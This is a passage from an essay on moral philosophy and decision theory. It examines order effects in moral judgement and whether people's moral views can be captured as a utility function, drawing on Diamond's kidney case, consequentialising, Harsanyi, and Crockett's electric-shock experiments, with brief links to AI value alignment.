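However, errors in arithmetic usually become rarer with training and care, but these order effects didn't. Fifteen seconds is little time to think carefully, and years of training in ethics may not teach people to avoid order effects, so the result doesn't refute the reply. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* goes further and denies that order effects are noise hiding a stable moral category. On this account, the first case makes some features of the second stand out, as also happens when people classify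 things unrelated to morality.

Some order effects might come from good reasoning. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think that people who have condemned Push see no relevant difference in Switch, and condemn it too for the sake of consistency. Rehren and Blunden reply that Kumar and Campbell offer no empirical evidence for this, and that there are other plausible explanations, such as that people carry over the causal structure that stood out in the first case. Troop and Lagnado also found that some judgements became less like the one before, which a wish for consistency wouldn't explain.

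Emotion may not explain these order effects either. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2025) reports them in dilemmas written to arouse little emotion, even when people only had to say whether an act broke a rule.

Even if every order effect is a mistake, we have to say what the right answer would have been. Suppose a woman condemns both acts if she reads Push first, but only Push if she reads Switch first. We could remove the error by making her condemn both acts regardless of order, or by making her always condemn only Push. To choose between these corrections, we need a view about which of her judgements to trust, and we can't get that from the order effect.

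### Averaging, or keeping what survives

We could instead accept that order matters and average the conclusions over all orders, much as June Ku combines many continuations of a person's life. Ruth's average is 0.5, where she began. This is tolerable if her arguments are equally strong, but she doesn't reach that conclusion in either order.

The average also depends on how we weight the orders. If we count "for, then against" twice as heavily because parents usually think of danger first, Ruth's average rises to 0.57 and reading the messages becomes permissible on balance. With ten arguments, there are 3,628,800 orders to weight. The list of arguments isn't fixed either, because what Ruth thinks of next depends on what she has already concluded, so she would think of some arguments in some orders but not in others.

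A more cautious method keeps only the conclusions that survive every order. Suppose the argument against reading the messages were much stronger, and always moved Ruth by 0.4. She would end at 0.4 in one order and 0.2 in the other, so she would think it wrong either way. The 2015 averages divide up in the same manner. People rated Push on the bad side of the scale whether it came first or second, but Switch changed sides. (Averages can hide individuals who changed their minds in both directions.)

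This method needs no weights, but it leaves some questions unanswered, and it is useful only if enough important conclusions survive. It must also limit which orders of arguments count. A skilled propagandist could probably find a sequence of arguments that leads some people to accept almost anything, and if that sequence counts, very few conclusions will survive. Excluding it as manipulation requires a standard of fair persuasion, which is partly a moral standard.

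### What evidence of convergence would look like

Researchers could give groups of people the same dozen arguments about eating meat, in different orders, over several weeks, then let everyone reread them and ask for their views a year later. If the groups disagreed at first but grew closer, that would be evidence of convergence, although people might just have drifted back to what their friends think. A lasting gap would suggest that the order had led the groups to different stable views. If individuals kept changing their minds in ways unrelated to the order, Dai's random walk would look more likely.

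Schwitzgebel thinks a philosopher's opinion is unstable and may go one way today and the other way next month, rather than being permanently changed by reading one case first. A reader suggested telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel didn't know whether this would reduce the effect or increase it by making them more anxious to be consistent. He added that their answers might become more stable without becoming any more accurate.

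The order in which cases happen to be introduced could also affect a whole discipline. Most moral philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley onto a loop where hitting one man will stop it, as in Ned's case. In 2008, Michael Otsuka wondered whether they think so because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the loop alongside the ordinary switch case. He showed his students a footbridge case first, then a loop case of his own, and most of those who gave an opinion said that killing the one was impermissible in both. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they defended. However, authors may not present the cases in the order in which they first encountered them.

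## Whether moral judgements can be turned into a utility function

Even if a person's moral views are stable and don't depend on the order in which she heard the arguments for them, anyone who wanted to act on those views or give them to another reasoner might still want them expressed as numbers. June Ku's program turns each person's preferences into a utility function, and Armstrong and Christiano also aim to produce one. Decision theorists know exactly what conditions preferences must meet to take this form, and ordinary moral judgements seem to violate all of them.

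### What the theorem requires and delivers

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions, or axioms, for preferences between prospects, which are outcomes or gambles between outcomes. Later writers reworded the axioms. *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* (Heath, 1988) uses the economist Jacob Marschak's version, and another common version has four axioms. Below, A ≽ B means that a person thinks A at least as good as B, A ≻ B that she thinks A better, and A ~ B that she thinks them equally good. The expression pA + (1 − p)C means a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

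| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two prospects | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Her comparisons form a consistent order | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B is between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect doesn't change which is better | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p above 0 |

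If her preferences satisfy all four axioms, some function u gives each outcome a number such that she always prefers the prospect with the higher expected number. To find the expected number, we multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add up the results. If she breaks even one axiom, no such function exists.

Farah, for example, sits on a town council and wants to do what is morally best for the town, which may lose its clinic, its school or both. She gives 1 to keeping both and 0 to losing both. Keeping only the clinic seems to her exactly as good as a 70% chance of keeping both and a 30% chance of losing both, so it gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Suppose a similar comparison gives 0.4 for keeping only the school.

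These few judgements settle many others. One plan is certain to save exactly one of the two, with an equal chance of either, so it scores 0.55. Another has a 60% chance of saving both and otherwise saves neither, so it scores 0.6, and Farah should think it morally better. If she prefers the first plan, she has to revise an earlier judgement or break an axiom.

Farah's choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. She could double every number and add 5 without changing any comparison, much as we can switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. So 0.7 doesn't mean keeping the clinic is 70% as good as keeping both. The numbers don't measure pleasure either. Heath quotes the economist George Stigler as saying that the theory of demand is the same whether people maximise wealth, religious piety or their waistlines.

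The theorem starts from comparisons, but many moral judgements are verdicts on single acts. Someone who thinks that lying to a friend and stealing from a shop are both wrong may never have asked which is worse, let alone whether a one-in-three chance of the theft is worse than the lie. To build her utility function, we would have to ask her thousands of such questions, and she might invent many of the answers on the spot.

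### Tossing a coin for a kidney

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond described a case that seems to violate independence. In one version, Iris and Leo both need a kidney, and only one is available. They need it equally badly and have equal claims to it, so giving it to Iris is as good as giving it to Leo. Many people think tossing a coin would be better than either, because it would give each of them a fair chance.

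No utility function over these two equally good outcomes can rank the coin toss above giving Iris the kidney outright. If each outcome scores 1, the coin toss scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 1, which is also 1. Independence leads to the same result directly. Since "Leo gets it" and "Iris gets it" are equally good, they must stay equally good when we mix each of them half and half with "Iris gets it". The first mixture is the coin toss, and the second gives Iris the kidney for certain.

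A defender of the axiom can say that the coin toss adds nothing, because one patient gets a kidney and the other doesn't either way. But if Leo loses the toss, he can't complain that the doctor ignored his claim, whereas he could if she had just picked Iris.

The philosopher John Broome keeps both the axiom and the judgement by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Iris gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Iris gets the kidney because the doctor picked her". If the fair outcomes score 1 and the unfair ones 0.9, the toss scores 1, which is higher than the score for giving the kidney directly to either patient.

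This works for the kidney, but it needs a limit. If we could distinguish outcomes however we liked, we could explain away any apparent violation of independence by saying that the outcomes differed. Broome allows us to distinguish two outcomes only if it would be rational to prefer one of them to the other. Fairness passes this test, and the colour of the coin presumably doesn't. But then we have to make a moral judgement about which differences matter before we can write down the outcomes.

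The theorem also requires the person to rank some odd prospects. If "Iris gets the kidney after a fair toss" is an outcome, the person has to compare other prospects with one in which that outcome is certain, even though a toss that Iris was certain to win wouldn't be fair.

### Absolute priorities

Continuity fails if someone gives one consideration absolute priority over another. Naomi is organising a firework display. The best outcome is that the display goes ahead safely, cancelling it is worse, and a display that kills a bystander is far worse still. Continuity requires that there be some small risk of a death at which going ahead is exactly as good as cancelling.

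Naomi says that no risk to a life is worth taking for fireworks. We can assign a utility of 1 to a safe display, 0 to a death and 0.999999 to cancelling, but then she should go ahead whenever the risk of a death is below one in a million. Any utility below 1 for cancelling means she should accept some risk. She can't give cancelling a 1 either, because she thinks a safe display is better than none.

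In practice, Naomi probably doesn't give lives absolute priority, because she drives to meetings about the display and each journey carries a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian. Most people who say a life is beyond price accept such risks. Absolute priorities are more believable when they concern deliberate acts. Naomi might never kill somebody on purpose to improve the display, however large the improvement.

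We could describe such views with two numbers instead of one. The first measures how far an act violates the absolute rule. The second measures everything else and only breaks ties, as the second letter of a word does in a dictionary. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) reports that the philosopher James Dreier suggested something similar for an absolute ban on breaking promises. But if the first number is the probability of a violation, two acts will hardly ever tie exactly, so the second number will hardly ever matter.

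If Naomi ignored very small risks, say those below one in a million, she would be permitted to do either of two acts that each carry a risk of 0.6 in a million, but not both. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem of this kind for absolutist theories in 2006.

Another suggestion is to make the forbidden act infinitely bad. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, for example, an absolute rule against lying becomes the instruction that each person should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. This also goes wrong once there is any risk. A 1% chance and a 99% chance of an infinitely bad lie both have an expected value of minus infinity, so the function doesn't distinguish a small risk of lying from a large one.

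### Values that cannot be compared

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and leaving to join the Free French forces. The student may well think that neither choice is better, but that doesn't mean he thinks they are *equally* good. If they were equal, any small improvement to either choice would settle the matter. But learning that his mother's flat was slightly warmer than he had thought wouldn't make his decision any easier, so his judgements seem to break completeness.

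In many hard choices, he may have a complete ranking and not know what it is. But if he can think about his values for years without finding an answer, he has little reason to believe that there was one all along.

We can drop completeness and describe him with a set of utility functions instead of one. One option is better than another only if it scores higher on every function in the set. Suppose staying scores 10 for loyalty to his mother and 2 for duty to his country, and leaving scores 1 and 10. He thinks loyalty deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, but can't say exactly how much.

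| | Loyalty has 40% | Loyalty has 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Stay, with a warmer flat (10.5 for loyalty) | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Leave | 6.4 | 4.6 |

The warmer flat raises the score for staying on both functions, but staying still doesn't score higher than leaving on both. Both choices score higher on both functions than gambling away his mother's savings, which scores 0 on everything. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that anyone who satisfies the other axioms, with a suitable version of continuity, can be represented by a set of functions like this.

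A set of functions doesn't determine which choice the student should make, although it may permit either. Brown argues that an option counts as one of the best if no other option is better. For example, someone who promises to show a visitor one of Britain's most impressive sights can keep the promise with Salisbury Cathedral, provided no sight is more impressive, even if nobody can compare it with Stonehenge.

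This permission can leave someone worse off after a series of choices. The student could give up the warm flat to join the Free French, then change his mind and return to a cold one. Neither option he chose was worse than the one he gave up for it, but he ends up with a colder flat than he started with. To avoid this, he has to remember what he gave up, so his next choice depends on his past as well as his current options.

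### Killing one to prevent two killings

If Ines doesn't kill an innocent person, Jonas will kill two others. Many people think that Ines still mustn't kill. If Jonas had to choose between the same two outcomes, he should choose the one in which Ines kills one person, because in the other he kills two people himself. So on this view, Ines should choose the outcome with two killings, while Jonas should choose the outcome with one.

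Suppose that people count each killing they commit themselves as −10 and each killing by anybody else as −1. This needn't break any of the four axioms, because each person could have a utility function, but they can't all share one. Dreier and another philosopher, Douglas Portmore, accept this and give each agent a separate ranking.

| | Ines kills one | Jonas kills two |
|---|---|---|
| For Ines | −10 | −2 |
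| For Jonas | −1 | −20 |

With these numbers, neither of them may kill. But Ines should kill one person if that would prevent eleven killings by others. Some opponents of killing accept such an exception when enough lives are at stake. Anyone who rejects it however many lives are at stake needs an infinite penalty, which has the same problems with risk as the infinitely bad lie. The rankings may also have to change over time. If Ines mustn't kill someone today even to stop herself from killing two people next year, then today she has to rank killing one person now as worse than killing two next year.

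Philosophers call this strategy consequentialising. Consequentialists believe that the right act is the one with the best outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consequentialisers take a theory that seems to reject this view and look for a ranking of outcomes that gives the same, or nearly the same, verdicts. Dreier's method is to build whatever the theory considers relevant into the outcomes. If a theory prohibits breaking promises, for example, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence.

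Agent-relative rankings also make it harder to say what a bystander's utility function would be. Maria thinks that Ines shouldn't kill and that Jonas shouldn't either. To record both judgements, we need one function for what Ines should do and another for what Jonas should do. Neither function determines which outcome Maria should hope for if she can only watch. She might hope that fewer people die, while thinking that Ines would be wrong to kill to bring this about.

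### How far the repairs can go

Campbell Brown asked whether consequentialisers could absorb every moral theory. He defined consequentialism broadly, to make their task as easy as he could. There only has to be a single complete ranking of possible worlds, the same for all agents, such that the right options in any choice are the ones at the top. Brown proved that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

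- If different agents face the same options, the same options are right for all of them.
- At least one option is always right.
- If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in another choice where x is available.

The ban on killing fails the condition about different agents. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can fail the condition that at least one option is always right, because a person might be unable to obey them all. A ranking can't reproduce a situation where no option is right, since at least one option has to come top even when all of them are terrible.

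The last condition excludes some undemanding theories. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best available act. If the options produce 80, 100 and 120 units, 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If we replace 120 with 60, 80 becomes right, although 100 is still available.

The philosopher Ted Sider's theory, which lets people sacrifice their own interests, also fails this condition. On his view, an act is right if it produces the most well-being in total, or the most for everyone except the agent. In one example, Sam can give one unit of well-being each to himself and Kim, one to Kim alone, or one to himself alone.

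| Options | What Sam may do |
|---|---|
| Benefit both, or Kim alone | Either |
| Benefit Kim alone, or himself alone | Either |
| Benefit both, or himself alone | He must benefit both |

If "he may do either" meant that the options were equally good, the ranking of Sam's options would not be transitive. Benefiting both would be as good as benefiting Kim alone, and benefiting Kim alone would be as good as benefiting himself alone, but benefiting both would be better than benefiting himself alone. A more natural conclusion is that people may sometimes choose freely between options that aren't equally good. A utility function can't record that permission, because it only gives each option a number that is higher than, lower than or equal to another option's.

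Brown considers two obvious repairs, which are to rank outcomes relative to an agent or relative to the other options available. Ranking relative to an agent means ranking pairs such as "this world, for Ines" and "that world, for Jonas". But nobody has to choose between a world for Ines and a world for Jonas, so we could change the order of those two pairs without changing any verdict. Many rankings would therefore fit the verdicts equally well, and Brown concludes that there would be no single good for everyone to maximise.

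Brown's objection matters most to people who want to defend consequentialism. Someone who only wants to describe Ines's judgements can ignore Jonas's ranking and doesn't need a theory of the good. But Kantians and Aristotelians may still object. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that consequentialisers can't restate even these standard Kantian and Aristotelian theories in consequentialist terms.

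If consequentialisers could restate every moral theory in consequentialist terms, they would face the charge that their own theory was empty. "An act is right if it has the best outcome" would mean no more than "an act is right if it is right". Brown thinks his results answer this charge because they show that consequentialism rules out some theories. He compares "the good" to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things released. "The thing that burning releases is released by burning" is false, though it sounds trivially true, because there is no such thing. Similarly, there may be no one thing that everyone ought to maximise.

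A milder version of the charge applies to utility functions. Farah's scale was useful because a few answers let us predict many others. If we have to add fairness to the outcomes, then who did what, when they did it, and what else they could have done, each answer covers fewer cases. Eventually, every case might be its own outcome, with a number chosen to fit a verdict we already had. The function would be correct, but we couldn't use it to predict the person's judgement of a new case.

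Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* defends ranking the worlds an agent could bring about by how much the agent *ought* to prefer them. This may be a good way to state a moral theory. But to construct the ranking, we have to know what people ought to prefer, which is most of what we wanted to learn from the ranking.

### Moral preferences and the rest

Even if we could describe a person's preferences with a utility function, it would include nonmoral ones, such as her taste in ice cream. *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) distinguishes two kinds of preference. A person's subjective preferences are those she actually has, which may strongly favour herself and her friends. Her ethical preferences are those she has when she seriously tries to give everybody's interests the same weight.

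The economist John Harsanyi proposed a thought experiment to identify a person's ethical preferences. She has to choose between societies, knowing that she has an equal chance of becoming anyone in the society she picks, with that individual's tastes. If she satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, she will choose the society with the highest average utility.

Heath gives the example of a choice between a richer society with slavery and a poorer one with equality before the law. Suppose the richer society has nine free people with a well-being of 0.9 and one slave with 0.1, while everybody in the poorer one has 0.8. The averages are 0.82 and 0.80, so Harsanyi's rule favours the society with slavery. Harsanyi could reply that 0.1 is far too high for a slave. But critics such as the economist Amartya Sen think that a moral theory should take into account how well-being is distributed,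 not just the average.

Harsanyi also had a theorem that doesn't use the thought experiment. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that the theorem assumes that individual and moral judgements both follow expected utility theory, and that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. It follows that moral utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Diamond's case was an objection to applying the axioms to moral judgements. He accepted independence for a person's own choices but not for choices on behalf of society, where fairness between people matters.

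Adding up people's utilities is also difficult in practice because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. We could double all of Leo's numbers and still describe his preferences correctly, but his interests would then count twice as much in the sum. We need some other way to put different people on the same scale, and Heath reports that most economists considered such comparisons theoretically meaningless.

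Harsanyi's test only works for people whose morality is impartial. Suppose a mother thinks that she ought to save her own child before two strangers, and that any other parent ought to do the same. Her view passes the test that Yudkowsky's reader proposed, because she would apply it even to parents who saw nothing wrong with saving the strangers first. Harsanyi would still have to classify it as merely subjective, although she would say it was one of her deepest moral beliefs.

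Harsanyi also wanted to ignore preferences formed rashly or in strong excitement and to use people's "true" preferences, which they would have after due reflection and with all the relevant information. Heath objects that this leaves the observer to decide how much reflection is due and which information is relevant. Peter can imagine being Paul, but if Paul has calm moods and wild ones, Peter must decide which Paul to imagine, and will probably use his own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about biases led to the same difficulty.

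### The price of an electric shock

Molly Crockett, whose model of aversion to bad prospects came up earlier, has measured part of a moral utility function in the laboratory. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014), she, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues measured how much money people would give up to spare themselves or a stranger from pain.

*Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, a University of Oxford paper, describes an experiment with 80 pairs of adults. One member of each pair, the decider, made 150 to 160 choices alone at a computer. A typical choice was between 7 shocks with £10 and 10 shocks with £15. The shocks were for the decider in half the choices and for the other person, the receiver, in the other half, but the decider always got the money. The two members of a pair never met, and the choices were secret. At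 the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

The researchers adjusted the current for each person, because a shock that one volunteer found unbearable might be barely noticeable to another. In AlterNet's *How the Threat of Electric Shocks Gave Fascinating Insight*, Crockett says that volunteers had rated shocks of this strength 8 out of 10, where 10 was intolerable. She compares them to a bee sting that lasts half a second.

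| Average price per shock | Shocks to the decider | Shocks to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent a shock | 20p | 40p |
| Money required to add a shock | 30p | 50p |

On average, people put a higher price on a stranger's pain than on their own. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give the equation that best described these choices:

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

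V is the value of choosing the option with more shocks, Δm is the extra money and Δs is the number of extra shocks. The number κ (kappa) measures aversion to harm, and each person has one κ for shocks to herself and another for shocks to others. If V is positive, she will probably take the money. A second formula turns V into the probability that she does, which allows for lapses.

On average, people required 30p for each added shock to themselves and 50p for each added shock to a stranger. With money in pounds, these prices give a κ of about 0.23 for shocks to oneself and 0.33 for shocks to a stranger. If someone with these values is offered £1.60 for four extra shocks to herself, V is about +0.31 and she will probably accept. If the shocks would go to a stranger instead, V is about −0.27 and she will probably refuse.

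This is a utility function for a small part of moral life, and it predicts choices people haven't yet made. The prices also suggest that few deciders regarded hurting a stranger for money as absolutely forbidden. In a later experiment that Yu and colleagues describe, participants judged other people's choices. They assigned more blame for causing extra shocks, but less when the profit was larger.

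But the prices are less stable than a utility function requires. People required 10p more to add a shock than they would pay to prevent one, so the value of a shock depended on the starting point. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (Zhang, Ni and Li, 2025), 80 people made 240 choices each. They were more averse to shocking others than themselves when the shocks earned them money, as in Crockett's experiment, but not when the shocks let them avoid losing it. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* reproduced Crockett's result, but also found that people were less willing to accept pain for somebody else's benefit than for their own. When Crockett offered her deciders the chance to give some of their winnings to charity, they kept about 80%.

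We could include gains, losses and charities in the outcomes, as Broome did with fairness. But the people themselves may not accept that a stranger's pain matters less when the money is a loss. If they don't, the change in price is a mistake, and we have to decide which price is right.

Harsanyi's distinction is hard to apply here as well. An impartial decider should put the same price on her own shocks and the stranger's. These deciders didn't, and most favoured the stranger. Crockett can't rule out that some of them spared the stranger to avoid feeling guilty. A wish to avoid guilt looks like a subjective preference, but it could lead to the same choices as concern for the stranger.

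### Reasons and new arguments

A high κ for others could mean that a decider minds their pain more than her own, or that money loses some of its value for her if she gets it by hurting someone. In a later brain-scanning study, Crockett and her colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. In people who favoured the stranger more, one region that responds to profit reacted less to money earned from the stranger's pain, compared with money earned from their own. Regions that responded to pain showed no such relationship.

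Gita and Henrik have the same κ and refuse the same offers, but for different reasons. Gita refuses because shocks hurt, and Henrik because he thinks nobody should profit from another person's pain. These reasons matter when circumstances change. If they learn that the money will go to a hospital, nobody could predict from κ that Henrik's objection will no longer apply while Gita's still will.

We could add the hospital to the outcomes, but only after noticing that it made a difference. Particularists doubt that anyone could list every such difference in advance. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, also think that a function of outcomes alone leaves out too much. They want it to include the initial situation, the action, the result, the person judging and the time, and they want people to update it regularly, much as they vote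 in elections. Including the time lets the function record that someone changed her mind, but not why she did or whether she was right to.

The axioms also can't be used to judge whether a change in someone's moral views is an improvement, because they only concern preferences at one time. A man who thinks slavery is acceptable could satisfy all four axioms, change his mind after hearing a good argument against it, and satisfy them again with a different utility function. To call the change an improvement, we need a standard for good arguments, and neither function contains one.

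In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues want to express moral theories as algorithms, but they expect people to keep revising them. In one example, a program that matches kidneys to patients gives priority to those in better general health. Somebody checks the results and finds that poorer patients, who are more often ill in other ways, rarely get a kidney under this rule, which had seemed reasonable. People then compare the rule with their judgement about these patients and change one or the other. Perhaps a program could make such revisions too. It would need to take in objections as well as prospects, and return a new utility function. Wei Dai asked Yudkowsky for roughly this algorithm.
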